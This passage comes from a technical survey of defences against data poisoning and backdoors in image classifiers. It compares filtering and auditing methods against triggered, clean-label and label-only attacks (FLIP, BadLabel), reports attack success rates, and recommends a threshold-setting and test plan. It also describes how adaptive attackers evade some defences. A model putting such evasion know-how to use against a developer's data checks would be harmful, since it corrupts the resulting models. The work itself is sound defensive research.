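Loss scanning did worst on random label errors, because a high loss usually means that the label is wrong. Its failure on BadNets is more surprising, because the high-loss images should have been mostly clean if the network had learned the poison first. But *Anti-Backdoor Learning* had noted that some poisoned examples still have a high loss after five epochs. On traffic signs, loss scanning selected only about a quarter as many BadNets poisons as random selection did, so how well it works also depends on the dataset. Loss scanning took 210 seconds on CIFAR-10, and Meta-Sift took about 500.

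The images selected by Meta-Sift worked well as trusted sets. On traffic signs with a BadNets backdoor, the ASR after I-BAU was 10.65% with 1,000 of those images, 12.58% with 1,000 known clean images, and 96.55% with 1,000 images chosen at random from the poisoned data.

The subset Meta-Sift selects can't replace the training set, because it stays pure across different attacks only up to about 5% of the data. For traffic signs, that is around 2,000 images, too few to train an accurate classifier. The method also fails when its main assumption is false. When half the images labelled as the target class carried BadNets poison, about 27 of the 100 images it selected from that class were poisoned.

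Zeng and colleagues also tried to defeat Meta-Sift by adding small changes that gave poisoned images a low loss on a clean model. The selected sets stayed clean, but this is limited evidence of robustness because only one of the three attacks tested, BadNets, remained strong after the changes, with an ASR of 88.92%. The changes reduced the Narcissus attack's ASR from 100% to 5.78%.

### Prototypes and negative weights

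*Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (PGRL) uses ten trusted images per class to judge examples by their features instead of their loss. The network first trains on only the trusted images for five epochs. PGRL then averages the features of each class's trusted images to get a prototype for that class. During the remaining 50 epochs, it applies two tests to each training image.

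The first test assigns the image the class of its nearest prototype. The image is used in training only if this class matches its recorded label. PGRL also requires each batch to be spread roughly evenly over the classes, because early in training all the images may lie closest to one prototype, and the network would then learn only that class. Without this requirement, clean accuracy was 16% and the ASR was 99%.

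The second test measures how close the image is to the trusted images of its recorded class. Let $q_i$ be a closeness score, $q_{\min}$ the lowest score in the dataset, and $\tau$ a threshold that 90% of the images exceed. The weight is

$$w_i = \begin{cases} 1 & q_i > \tau \\[4pt] 2\,\dfrac{q_i - q_{\min}}{\tau - q_{\min}} - 1 & q_i \le \tau. \end{cases}$$

The most distant image gets a weight of $-1$. As in PIPD, the negative weight makes the network unlearn the image's recorded label until it no longer predicts it. Ren and colleagues had ruled out negative weights because they can make training unstable, but stopping the unlearning once the prediction changes limits this risk.

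The two tests catch different attacks. The AdapBlend attack adds cover samples, which are images that carry the trigger but keep their correct labels. These train the network to ignore the trigger while the poisoned images train it to predict the target class, so the network learns the backdoor more slowly than the clean data. It therefore still represents a truck image with the trigger as a truck, and the first test rejects the image's false label. Without cover samples, the network learns the trigger early and places the poisoned images near the target class's prototype, so they pass the first test.

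The table shows the share of poisoned CIFAR-10 images that each method detected at two poisoning rates. Pattern is a dirty-label attack with a small patch, and Freq is a clean-label attack with a faint high-frequency trigger.

| Method | Pattern, 5% | Pattern, 0.3% | AdapBlend, 5% | AdapBlend, 0.3% | Freq, 5% | Freq, 0.3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABL | 95% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 93% | 1% |
| ASD | 100% | 12% | 39% | 33% | 91% | 62% |
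| DBD | 99% | 100% | 97% | 100% | 30% | 64% |
| PGRL, label test only | 1% | 5% | 98% | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| PGRL, weights only | 98% | 99% | 99% | 7% | 91% | 97% |
| PGRL, both | 99% | 100% | 96% | 86% | 93% | 93% |

ABL's detection again depended on the poisoning rate. In the two attacks without cover samples, it detected almost all the poison at 5% and almost none at 0.3%. ASD also put about half of the clean images in the suspect pool, so its figures overstate how well it separated poisoned images from clean ones.

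With both tests, PGRL kept the ASR below 2% and clean accuracy above 91% in all six cases. Each of the eight earlier defences in the comparison failed against at least one attack. Some of these failures reflect the small trusted set. For example, confusion training detected nearly all the poison with 2,000 trusted images, but lost accuracy with 100. PGRL took 4.4 hours, compared with 3.8 for ordinary training.

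PGRL still stopped the Pattern attack with one trusted image per class, but clean accuracy fell to 87% because PGRL rejected more clean images. The experiments varied the size of the trusted set but not its purity, so they don't show how many poisoned images the set could contain before the defense fails.

An attacker who knew how PGRL works could evade it, but the poison added almost nothing to the attack. PGRL's developers trained a network to generate clean-label triggers whose features resemble those of the target class, and the attack succeeded 66% of the time. The same triggers fooled the model 64% of the time when PGRL trained on unpoisoned data, so the attack exploited a weakness that classifiers have even without poisoning.

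### Using verified poisons as well

Someone who inspects a dataset to confirm that images are clean may also find some poisons, and *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) uses both. On CIFAR-10, its defence starts with two verified clean images from each class and two verified poisons, 22 images in total. The paper studies only clean-label attacks.

SAGE doesn't train anything on the poisoned data until it has finished filtering. It first trains a feature extractor on CIFAR-100, a separate dataset, so that images of the same class have similar features. It then estimates the probability that each image $i$ in the poisoned dataset is a poison:

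$$\hat g_i = \frac{\sum_{j} e^{\tau s_{ij}}\, g_j}{\sum_{j} e^{\tau s_{ij}}}.$$

The sum runs over the 22 verified images, $s_{ij}$ is the similarity between the features of images $i$ and $j$, and $g_j$ is 1 if image $j$ is poisoned and 0 if it is clean. The learned number $\tau$ sets how much more weight the most similar images get. SAGE removes image $i$ if $\hat g_i$ is at least 0.5, and a new classifier trains on the remaining images.

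Because the clean images outnumber the poisons by ten to one, SAGE removes an image only if it is noticeably more similar to the poisons than to the clean images. Suppose its similarity is $a$ to each of the two poisons and $b$ to each of the 20 clean images, on a scale from $-1$ to $1$. With $\tau = 13$, roughly the value in one set of runs, SAGE removes the image only if $a - b$ is at least $\ln 10 / 13 \approx 0.18$.

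Han and colleagues obtained their best results against attacks that have no trigger and make the model misclassify one chosen test image. With 500 poisons in CIFAR-10, SAGE found at least 480 on average while removing fewer than 1,000 images, and the attacks succeeded in at most 5% of trials. When the researchers discarded the 1,000 images that Meta-Sift ranked lowest, they removed no more than 105 of the poisons. Meta-Sift was not designed for that use, and the result shows that a ranking can keep nearly all poisons out of its highest places without concentrating them in the lowest.

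Backdoors were harder to remove. The attacker poisoned 10% of the target class, or 1% of the training set. The three "Wicked" attacks select the images on which a given trigger will be most effective.

| Attack | ASR, no defence | ASR, SAGE | Clean accuracy, no defence | Clean accuracy, SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91.2% | 13.1% | 95.2% | 92.8% |
| Wicked-BadNets | 89.7% | 27.2% | 94.7% | 94.9% |
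| Wicked-Blended | 93.8% | 46.2% | 94.7% | 94.7% |
| Wicked-SIG | 93.7% | 34.0% | 94.5% | 94.0% |

A backdoor that works on 13% to 46% of triggered images is still dangerous. Another defence, FLARE, reduced the ASR of the Wicked attacks to about 10% or less, but left clean accuracy at only 46% to 55%. SAGE therefore offers the better compromise in these tests.

The choice of verified images matters more than their number. In tests on the triggerless attacks, SAGE removed about 200 clean images when the verified clean images were balanced, but between 1,500 and 2,200 when they were selected at random. A clean image from a class with no verified example can easily end up closer to a poison than to any verified clean image.

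Finding even two poisons could take a lot of work. At a poisoning rate of 1%, a worker who misses 86% of clean-label poisons would have to check about 1,430 images on average to find two, and would wrongly flag about 130 clean images in the process. Han and colleagues therefore assume that a forensic expert examines each image carefully. They did not test what happens when the expert passes a poison as clean, or when an attacker makes the poisons differ so much that knowing two would help little in finding the rest.

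## Backdoors made only of wrong labels

SAGE finds poisons by their resemblance to known poisoned images, so it works only against attackers who alter images. A label-only backdoor changes only the labels, so it is the most direct test of whether noisy-label methods can stop a backdoor. The attacker chooses the false labels so that training on them has nearly the same effect as training on images with a trigger.

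*Label Poisoning is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023) describes two situations in which an attacker controls only the labels. In the first, a developer pays anonymous crowdworkers to label images, and some of them collude. In the second, called knowledge distillation, a developer trains a new model on clean images using another model's predictions as labels. Researchers had regarded distillation as a defence against backdoors. Distilling an ordinary backdoored model did produce a new model with an attack success rate (ASR) of only 0.2%, but the ASR was 98.7% when the predictions were designed to pass the backdoor on.

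### How labels alone can teach a trigger

In the linear model described earlier, each training image changes a feature's weight in proportion to the feature's value in that image. If the trigger is a white square that no clean image contains, its feature is 0 on every clean image, and no choice of labels can change its weight. A label-only attack therefore needs a trigger that clean images already contain to some extent. The trigger in the main experiments is a faint wave pattern across the whole image, which changes each pixel by at most 6/255. Every photograph matches this pattern a little more or a little less, so the photograph's label can affect what the network learns about the pattern.

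Two results fit this explanation. The attack of Jha and colleagues reached an ASR of 29.9% with a trigger that alters only three pixels. In *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* (2025), Xu, Yang and colleagues found that the same attack also failed on MNIST. They suggest that plain grey digits contain too little variation to build such triggers from.

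The attack, FLIP, looks for wrong labels that would change a network's weights much as triggered images would. The choice of images to relabel matters far more than the number. When FLIP changed 1,500 CIFAR-10 labels (3%), the network classified 99.8% of triggered trucks as deer. When Jha and colleagues labelled 1,500 randomly chosen trucks "deer", the ASR was 23.0%. Relabelling the images that most resembled the trigger raised it only to 32.0%, so FLIP relies on something less obvious than visual similarity.

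Dey and Islam counted the changes in a FLIP label set for the same pair of classes. Of the 1,500 false labels, 1,297 were on trucks and 1,209 were "deer". The frequency of each wrong label in each class would therefore be much the same for FLIP as for random relabelling, although FLIP installs a backdoor and random relabelling mostly doesn't. Noisy-label methods that model errors only by class can't detect this difference.

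FLIP lowers clean accuracy from 92.38% to 89.87% in the tests by Jha and colleagues. About a quarter of the trucks have wrong labels but look like any other trucks, so the network also makes more mistakes on ordinary images. A BadNets attack lowers clean accuracy less because no correctly labelled image contains its trigger.

### Noisy-label training against label-only attacks

The gradient filter's guarantee covers attackers who change only labels, but it doesn't rule out a backdoor, because it allows a small error in the average gradient. A small error in the right direction is enough for FLIP to work.

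Xu and colleagues tested five noise-robust training methods, including DivideMix, self-paced learning and bootstrapping, against a different label-only attack, and none stopped it. They say this is because the network learns a consistent rule from the false labels, whereas these methods are designed for random errors.

They also tested nine backdoor defences against FLIP. ASD left an ASR of 62.2% and PIPD left 66.9%. MSPC did best, at 17.2%. ABL left 99.0%, but this is weak evidence about FLIP in particular, because ABL also left an ASR of 72.5% against BadNets in the same experiment and reduced clean accuracy to 41%. There is still reason to expect ABL to do poorly against FLIP, because ABL isolates suspected examples after 20 epochs and FLIP took more than 20 to become effective, compared with 11 for BadNets.

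### Three ways to audit labels

A defender can also check the labels before training the final model, delete the suspicious examples and train on the rest. Dey and Islam compared several such audits. Each audit uses an image's features, the numbers that a network computes for it, to give the image a suspicion score.

The nearest-neighbour test compares an image's label with the labels of the $k$ images whose features are most similar. If $m_i$ of the neighbours of image $i$ carry a different label from it, its score is

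$$d_i = \frac{m_i}{k}.$$

Suppose a truck is labelled "deer", and of its 20 neighbours, 14 are labelled "truck" and six "deer". Its score is 0.7, but would be 0.3 if it were labelled "truck". The six "deer" neighbours could also be mislabelled trucks, so false labels that lie close together make one another look less suspicious.

The prototype test compares an image with the average of each class. Let $\tilde y_i$ be the recorded label of image $i$, $f_i$ its features, and $\mu_c$ the average features of all images labelled $c$, with $f_i$ and $\mu_c$ scaled to length 1. The score is

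$$p(i) = \max_c\, f_i \cdot \mu_c \;-\; f_i \cdot \mu_{\tilde y_i}.$$

If the truck image has a similarity of 0.80 to the "truck" average and 0.35 to the "deer" average, it scores 0.45 when labelled "deer" and 0 when labelled "truck". PGRL also uses prototypes, but computes them from trusted images. Here the defender has no trusted images, and on the dog-to-cat pair nearly a quarter of the images labelled "cat" are mislabelled. Dey and Islam therefore calculate each average, drop the 20% of the class's images farthest from it, and recalculate it.

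*Confident Learning* (2019) introduced a widely used method for finding ordinary label errors, and its tests uncovered existing ones in ImageNet, MNIST and a collection of Amazon reviews. The method uses predicted probabilities. A classifier first predicts each image's class without having trained on that image. For each class $j$, the method then averages the probability of $j$ over the set $X_j$ of images labelled $j$:

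$$t_j = \frac{1}{|X_j|}\sum_{x \in X_j} \hat p_j(x).$$

This average is the threshold for belonging to the class. If $t_{\text{dog}} = 0.7$, an image labelled "cat" counts as a likely dog when the classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.75. Each class has its own threshold because the classifier is generally less sure about some classes than others. The method counts such cases for every pair of classes to estimate how many labels are wrong and which ones to remove.

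### Features that never learned the labels

Dey and Islam kept the labels and tests fixed and changed only the source of the features. One source was a ResNet-32 trained on the poisoned labels. Another was DINOv2, a public network that learned from images without labels. As a control, they trained a ResNet-32 on the correct labels, which a real defender wouldn't have.

They measured the rankings with AUROC and AUPRC. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen mislabelled image gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen correctly labelled one, with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUPRC depends more on the top of the ranking. It averages precision over all levels of recall as the defender deletes images from the top down. Precision is the share of deleted images that are mislabelled, and recall is the share of all mislabelled images deleted so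 far. Since 3% of the labels are wrong, a random ranking would have an AUPRC of about 0.03.

On the dog-to-cat pair, the neighbour test had an AUROC of 0.546 with the poisoned network's features and 0.967 with DINOv2. In the control it reached 0.995. The AUPRC shows the same effect for both tests and both pairs:

| Source of features | Neighbours, truck to deer | Neighbours, dog to cat | Prototypes, truck to deer | Prototypes, dog to cat |
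|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32, poisoned labels | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| DINOv2, smaller version | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| DINOv2, larger version | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| ResNet-32, correct labels | 0.97 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The control shows that a ResNet-32 trained with labels produces excellent features for this purpose until it fits the false labels. Jha and colleagues had observed the cause directly. During training, the features of the relabelled images begin to merge with those of the target class. A dog image that the attacker labelled "cat" then has cat images as neighbours in feature space, so its label looks normal. In attacks that alter images, DBD avoids the same problem by learning features without labels, and CGD avoids it by using CLIP.

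Frozen features don't help every detector. Activation clustering splits each class into two groups, on the assumption that the poison forms one of them. Within the class "cat", its AUROC fell from 0.903 on the poisoned network's features to 0.122 on DINOv2's. The poisoned network has learned to treat the relabelled dogs differently from the cats, which creates a group for clustering to find. DINOv2 has not learned to do this, and activation clustering doesn't check whether an image fits its label.

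### What the small-loss rule costs here

Dey and Islam also ranked images by their loss under the fully trained poisoned network. To catch 90% of the false labels, this filter had to delete 14,382 correctly labelled images on truck to deer and 29,393 on dog to cat. The prototype audit on DINOv2 features deleted 69 and 2,082 respectively.

Finding the exact 90% point requires knowing which labels are false, so a defender couldn't use this procedure, and the comparison only measures how good the rankings are. It is also a hard test for the small-loss rule, because the losses are measured after 200 epochs, when the network has fitted almost all the labels. Measuring them earlier might separate the groups better, but Dey and Islam didn't try that.

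### After retraining

For the main test, Dey and Islam deleted suspicious images and trained a new network on the rest. To decide how many to delete, they counted the images whose label differed from that of more than half their neighbours, which a defender can do without knowing anything about the attack. The comparison includes SPECTRE, which searches each class for images that are statistical outliers in a poisoned network's features. Jha and colleagues had recommended SPECTRE after it reduced FLIP's ASR to 1.7%. The figures are averages over three training runs.

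| Pair | Defence | Images deleted | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck to deer | None | 0 | 89.47% | 99.7% |
| Truck to deer | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.94% | 1.0% |
| Truck to deer | Prototype audit | 2,981 | 92.23% | 0.2% |
| Dog to cat | None | 0 | 89.33% | 94.7% |
| Dog to cat | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.12% | 51.3% |
| Dog to cat | Prototype audit | 2,728 | 91.88% | 24.3% |

The audit removed the truck-to-deer backdoor, and clean accuracy came within half a point of the 92.57% that a network trained on correct labels achieved. It removed most of the dog-to-cat backdoor. Confusion between dogs and cats accounts for only about 6 points of the remaining 24.3%.

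SPECTRE deleted a fifth of every class because it had to work without knowing the target class. When told the target class, it found 83% of the false labels on dog to cat while also removing 1,739 correctly labeled images, which made it roughly as efficient as the prototype audit. The audit is also faster, since computing the DINOv2 features took 8% as long as training the network, whereas SPECTRE needs a full training run on the poisoned data before it can score images.

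### Why a better ranking can leave a worse model

In another test, every audit used DINOv2 features and deleted the same number of images for each task (2,981 on truck to deer and 2,728 on dog to cat), so any difference in ASR comes from which images the audit chose. Each result comes from a single run, which is why the prototype audit's ASR on dog to cat differs slightly from the average above.

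| Audit | Truck to deer: AUPRC | Truck to deer: ASR | Dog to cat: AUROC | Dog to cat: AUPRC | Dog to cat: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours | 0.614 | 8.6% | 0.967 | 0.348 | 53.6% |
| Prototypes | 0.976 | 0.2% | 0.951 | 0.727 | 25.7% |
| Confident Learning | 0.584 | 51.3% | 0.959 | 0.353 | 67.3% |

On dog to cat, Confident Learning had a higher AUROC than the prototype audit but left the ASR 2.6 times as high. This is because AUROC covers the whole ranking, while the defender deletes only about the top 5%. AUROC can still be close to 0.95 if 5% of the correctly labelled images rank above most of the mislabelled ones. But 5% of the 48,500 correctly labelled images is 2,425, nearly as many as the defender deletes in total.

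The prototype audit had the highest AUPRC on both pairs, so AUPRC is a better guide, but it doesn't predict the ASR either. On truck to deer, Confident Learning and the neighbour test had similar AUPRCs, 0.584 and 0.614, but left ASRs of 51.3% and 8.6%. Perhaps some false labels matter more to the backdoor than others. Dey and Islam also report smaller reversals, in which a slightly better ranking left an ASR about 3 points higher. These are weak evidence, because the ASR on dog to cat varied by a similar amount between training runs.

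Catching more false labels doesn't always help. In one comparison, two audits caught 45.0% and 28.4% of them, but the attack success rates after retraining differed by only about 2 points, too little to distinguish from chance. A defender therefore has to judge an audit by testing the retrained model.

### Similar classes and attackers who know the audit

The audit worked best on trucks and deer because the two look so different. Dey and Islam counted how many images of one class an attacker could give another class's label without a majority of neighbours disagreeing. For trucks labelled "deer" the number was zero. The other pairs they attacked all left some room:

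| Pair | Images that could pass | ASR, no defence | ASR, prototype audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck to deer | 0 | 99.7% | 0.2% |
| Car to truck | 72 | 99.4% | 24.6% |
| Cat to dog | 82 | 94.4% | 24.4% |
| Dog to cat | 265 | 94.7% | 24.3% |

The count separates the first pair from the rest but doesn't predict how much of the backdoor survives, since 72 and 265 images led to the same ASR. Of the 90 possible pairs in CIFAR-10, 29 have a count of zero, and Dey and Islam attacked only one of those 29. The calculation requires correct labels, so a defender can't use it to check a suspect dataset.

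An attacker who knows the audit can avoid label changes that it would flag. When Dey and Islam simulated this on dog to cat, the prototype audit, previously the best, found only 1.4% of the false labels, while the neighbour test found 58.5%. But evading the audit also weakened the attack. In the retraining tests, the ASR was between 14% and 24% whichever audit the defender used, and only 4 or 5 points higher with no audit. The simulated attacker chose which images to relabel but not which wrong labels to give them, so a more capable attacker might do better.

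All these results come from one dataset, one network design, one trigger and one poisoning rate. DINOv2 also suits CIFAR-10 unusually well, with a simple nearest-neighbour classifier on its features reaching 96.3% accuracy. On medical scans or satellite images, which look little like the photographs DINOv2 learned from, images of the same class might not lie close together, and the audit could then no longer detect wrong labels. Dey and Islam tested only deleting the suspicious images. Relabelling them, or training on them without labels as DivideMix does, might remove more of the backdoor.

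### Label errors that defeat noisy-label methods without a backdoor

An attacker can reverse the small-loss signal without a trigger by changing only labels. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024) designed label errors for this purpose in *BadLabel*. Unlike ordinary input-dependent errors, these fall on clear examples far from any class boundary and form clusters of mislabeled images. They reinforce one another during training, much as consistent trigger labels do. Networks fitted them before the correct labels, and after five epochs the wrong labels had the lower loss.

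The table gives each method's best test accuracy on CIFAR-10. The first column of results is for random errors at a rate of 40%, and the others are for BadLabel errors at increasing rates.

| Training method | Random, 40% | BadLabel, 20% | BadLabel, 40% | BadLabel, 60% | BadLabel, 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79.9% | 76.8% | 58.8% | 39.6% | 17.8% |
| Co-teaching | 84.8% | 80.4% | 56.8% | 14.4% | 10.5% |
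| DivideMix | 95.1% | 84.8% | 58.4% | 28.4% | 6.9% |
| Robust DivideMix | 94.8% | 92.1% | 86.7% | 76.5% | 27.4% |

At 40% BadLabel noise, co-teaching and DivideMix did no better than ordinary training, and at 60% they did much worse, because both rely on the small-loss rule. At 80%, DivideMix's accuracy fell below the 10% expected from guessing, so it had learned to give wrong answers. These noise rates are far higher than a backdoor needs, and both methods still helped at 20%.

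The remedy that Zhang and colleagues propose, Robust DivideMix, changes how DivideMix makes its first split. After a short warm-up, it shifts every label in the direction that most increases the loss. If $Y$ holds the recorded labels, with a 1 for the recorded class and 0 elsewhere, the shifted labels are

$$\tilde Y = Y + \lambda\, \nabla_Y\, \ell(Y, f(X)).$$

For cross-entropy, this adds $-\lambda \ln p_c$ to each class $c$, so the classes that the network considers least likely gain the most. The method then recomputes the losses. Two invented examples with $\lambda = 0.2$ show how the order can reverse, if the class with the largest value becomes the new label:

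| Training example | $p$, recorded class | $p$, least likely class | Shifted value, recorded class | Shifted value, least likely class | Loss before | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong label, already fitted | 0.98 | 0.0005 | 1.00 | 1.52 | 0.02 | 7.60 |
| Correct label, partly fitted | 0.60 | 0.01 | 1.10 | 0.92 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

The network predicts the wrong label with such high confidence that it gives some other class almost no probability. The shift is then enough to change the prediction, and the loss jumps. When the label is correct, the prediction stays the same. Robust DivideMix puts the examples with low loss after the shift in the clean pool and trains on both pools with MixMatch. It doesn't repeat the shift, because a badly chosen one can do serious harm. Later, it recomputes the split from the ordinary losses, but only when they form two clearly separate groups.

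At 40% BadLabel noise, this raised accuracy by 28 points on CIFAR-10 but by only 4 on CIFAR-100. Under more ordinary errors it was less accurate than DivideMix, with 86.9% against 94.2% at 40% class-dependent noise and 61.6% against 82.0% at 80% random noise. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that $\lambda$ needs tuning, which is difficult for a defender who doesn't know what kind of errors the dataset contains.

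They didn't test the method on backdoors, and it might not find FLIP's false labels. The shift exposes wrong labels that the network has fitted within the first few epochs, but FLIP started slowly in the tests by Xu and colleagues, which suggests that the network learns FLIP's labels later.

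## Choosing a procedure and testing the trained model

A method that works when trucks carry a trigger and the false label "cat" may fail when the trigger is a stripe pattern on correctly labelled cats, or when the attack is FLIP, which changes only labels. Defenders rarely know which kind of poisoning a dataset contains, so choosing a method starts with asking what an attacker could have changed.

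### From data source to training method

1. List the attacks that the data source allows. A developer who takes the photographs but pays strangers to label them should expect label-only backdoors. One who downloads images and has trusted staff label them should mainly expect clean-label poison, because the attacker can't choose the labels. A dataset downloaded with its labels could contain any kind of poison, from more than one attacker.
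2. Find out whether a trusted set is possible. ASD and PGRL need only about 100 images, but four poisoned ones were enough to break ASD. Images that the developer collected and labelled are safer than images picked from the suspect dataset.
3. Choose a scoring model that has not fitted the suspect labels, such as a public network or one that learned its features without labels. This exposes labels that contradict the image. Clean-label poison needs a second score, such as CGD's check for unusually low early loss. *UltraClean* compares each training image with two denoised copies and removes the images on which the noise has the largest effect inside the network.
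4. Decide whether to delete the suspects, ignore their labels or reweight them.
5. Retrain from random weights, because a network that has already learned the trigger usually keeps it.
6. Test the retrained network.

The fourth decision depends on how many clean examples the filter flags. ASD and DBD put about half of the data in the suspect pool, so deleting that pool would waste too much clean data. HARVEY flags far fewer clean images, and *Two Sides of the Same Coin* tested whether keeping its suspects as unlabelled data would improve the results. Across four attacks on CIFAR-10, keeping them lowered the average ASR from 0.8% to 0.2%. Deletion was still the better choice there, because keeping the suspects also lowered average clean accuracy from 93.3% to 92.9% and made the final training take six times as long. Reweighting makes most sense when the defender has a clean trusted set and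 expects mainly ordinary label errors.

The table compares the main options. Where timings exist, it gives total training time as a multiple of ordinary training time. Most of the timings come from *Two Sides of the Same Coin* and *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks*.

| Method | Extra data or knowledge | Best suited to | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative trimming | Estimated poisoning rate | Rare dirty-label poison | Several training runs | Scoring model learns the trigger |
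| Co-teaching, DivideMix | Noise rate for co-teaching | Ordinary label errors | Two networks | Both networks learn the trigger |
| ABL, PIPD | None | Quickly learned triggers | 1.1–1.2× | Rare or slowly learned poison |
| HARVEY | None | Quickly learned triggers | 1.8× | Clean images deleted with the poison |
| DBD | None | Dirty-label poison | 2.4–37× | Poison enters the clean pool |
| ASD | 100 trusted images | Dirty-label poison | 2.2× | Rare poison, some clean-label poison |
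| Reweighting | 100–1,000 trusted images | Ordinary label errors | 3× | Clean-label poison |
| PGRL | 100 trusted images | Dirty-label and clean-label poison | 1.2× | Triggers that also fool clean models |
| Feature audit | Public network | Label-only backdoors | 1.1× | Similar classes, unfamiliar images |

### How many poisons a filter can miss

Let $N_p$ be the number of poisoned examples and $N_c$ the number of clean ones. If a filter has recall $r$ (the share of poisons it catches) and false-positive rate $q$ (the share of clean examples it flags), then

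$$\text{poisons left} = (1-r)\,N_p, \qquad \text{clean examples flagged} = q\,N_c.$$

In the running example, a filter with 95% recall leaves 125 of the 2,500 poisons. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* reports that two attacks, Trojan and Dynamic, can succeed with 50 or 100 poisons. To leave at most 50, the filter needs a recall of at least $1 - 50/2{,}500 = 98\%$. If it also flags 1% of the 47,500 clean images, the defender loses 475 of them.

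The PGRL paper reports both rates for a small patch trigger on CIFAR-10, so its results are easy to apply here. The last two rows are for a poisoning rate of 0.3%, or 150 images.

| Filter | Poisons | Recall | False-positive rate | Poisons left | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABL | 2,500 | 95% | 1% | 125 | 475 |
| PGRL | 2,500 | 99% | 2% | 25 | 950 |
| DBD | 2,500 | 99% | 47% | 25 | 22,325 |
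| ABL | 150 | 2% | 5% | 147 | about 2,490 |
| PGRL | 150 | 100% | 3% | 0 | about 1,500 |

At the lower poisoning rate, ABL's filter flagged roughly 2,490 clean images and only three poisoned ones. With 150 poisoned images, a recall of 67% would have been enough to leave 50. A filter needs less recall when the poisoning rate is low, but this filter's recall fell much faster than the required recall.

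Fifty is only a planning figure, because some triggers need more poisoned examples than others. In *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, HARVEY missed about 73 of 5,000 WaNet poisons, and the retrained network had an ASR of only 1.22%. D-ST, which flags images whose features change unusually when the image is transformed, missed about 70 of 5,000 blended poisons and ended with an ASR of 55.48%. The difference may come from the trigger or from the training, since HARVEY deletes the examples it flags, while D-ST also uses them to train its feature extractor.

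The calculation applies most directly to deleting suspected poisons and then retraining. In the first row of the table, ABL kept the ASR below 10% despite missing 125 poisons, because it also unlearns the ones it detects.

### Setting thresholds with planted triggers

A small change in the cut-off can make the filter remove many clean examples. HARVEY's developers tried lowering its cut-off from a probability of 50% to about 0.7% by flagging every example with an ordinary cross-entropy loss below 5.0. The ASR stayed at or below about 3%, but clean accuracy fell from about 93% to between 84% and 90% because the filter removed too many clean images. They note that tuning the cut-off would help but requires knowing which examples are poisoned.

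Clean accuracy is a poor guide, though it is easier to measure. The same researchers tested CBD, a defence that trains a backdoored network, then trains a second one to share as little information with the first as possible. They chose the length of the first stage based on the final clean accuracy. Against the input-aware attack on ResNet-18, CBD reached a clean accuracy of 92.39% but had an ASR of 69.10%.

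A defender can create known poisons by planting them:

1. Copy the dataset, stamp a chosen trigger on a few hundred images, relabel them to a chosen class and record which ones they are.
2. Score the copy. For each possible threshold, note the share of planted images caught and the share of the whole dataset flagged.
3. Repeat with other triggers and poisoning rates, including clean-label poison. Choose a threshold that catches enough of the hardest planted poison without flagging too much of the dataset.
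4. Retrain on the filtered copy and measure the ASR of the planted trigger.
5. Apply the chosen threshold to the original dataset, which contains no planted images, and train the final model on the result.

Even if a filter catches all $n$ planted images, its true miss rate could be as high as $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$ at 95% confidence. For $n = 50$ that is 5.8%, or about 145 missed poisons in the running example. Supporting a recall of at least 98% at the same confidence takes at least 149 planted images with no misses. These bounds assume that each image is an independent test, but all the scores come from one training run, so the defender should repeat the experiment with different random starts.

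More fundamentally, the attacker's trigger may be harder to find than any the defender plants. A filter that misses a planted patch is probably inadequate, but catching the patch is little evidence that it would catch an unknown warping trigger. The planted images can also change how the network learns the real trigger. On traffic signs, Alex and colleagues found that a single-pixel trigger had an ASR of 1% alone but over 90% when the dataset contained other attacks. They suspect that a larger patch in the same corner made the network more sensitive to that area. A planted patch could have the same effect, making the real poison easier or harder to detect than in the original data.

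### The test plan

Planted triggers test the chosen threshold on the defender's own data. Testing the whole procedure also requires a reference dataset whose contents the defender knows, preferably similar in size and subject to the real one. For CIFAR-10, a reasonable set of runs would be:

| Run | Example setting | Weakness it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Several triggers | Patch, blended picture, warping, image-specific trigger | Dependence on one trigger type |
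| Low and high poisoning rates | 0.3%, 5% and 20% | Loss signal that disappears or reverses |
| Clean-label poison | SIG's stripes, label-consistent attack | Dependence on wrong labels |
| Several attacks at once | Different triggers and target classes | Dependence on a single target class |
| Label errors plus poison | 25% random errors, 5% poison | Confusion between errors and poison |
| No poison | Original dataset | Needless loss of clean accuracy |
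| Adaptive attacker | Trigger designed against this defence | Success only against attackers unaware of it |

A developer who buys labels from strangers should also test against a label-only attack such as FLIP. The settings should stay fixed across all runs, since a real defender can't adjust them to each attack.

The plan is practical for some methods but takes too long for others. Testing four triggers at three poisoning rates with five random starts requires 60 runs. On the hardware used in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, HARVEY would need about 57 hours for these runs and DBD about 48 days.

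### What to report

The main result is the ASR after retraining, because a good detection score doesn't guarantee a clean model. A model with a low ASR can still misclassify most triggered images. *BackdoorMBTI* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested fine-pruning, which removes neurons and then trains the network further, on a BadNets backdoor. The ASR fell from 94.86% to 2.37%, but the network assigned only 24.23% of triggered images to their true class. Huo and Wolter call this last measure poisoned accuracy and note that few papers report it.

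The defender should report clean accuracy for each class as well as overall. The 475 clean images lost in the calculation above are 1% of each class if the filter flags all classes equally, but 9.5% of the cats if it flags only cats. HARVEY rechecks the images it flags to limit this kind of loss in the target class. If a class is rare, the model could become unusable on that class while overall accuracy barely changes. The defender should also track accuracy on hard clean examples, such as test images that a clean reference model classifies correctly but with low confidence.

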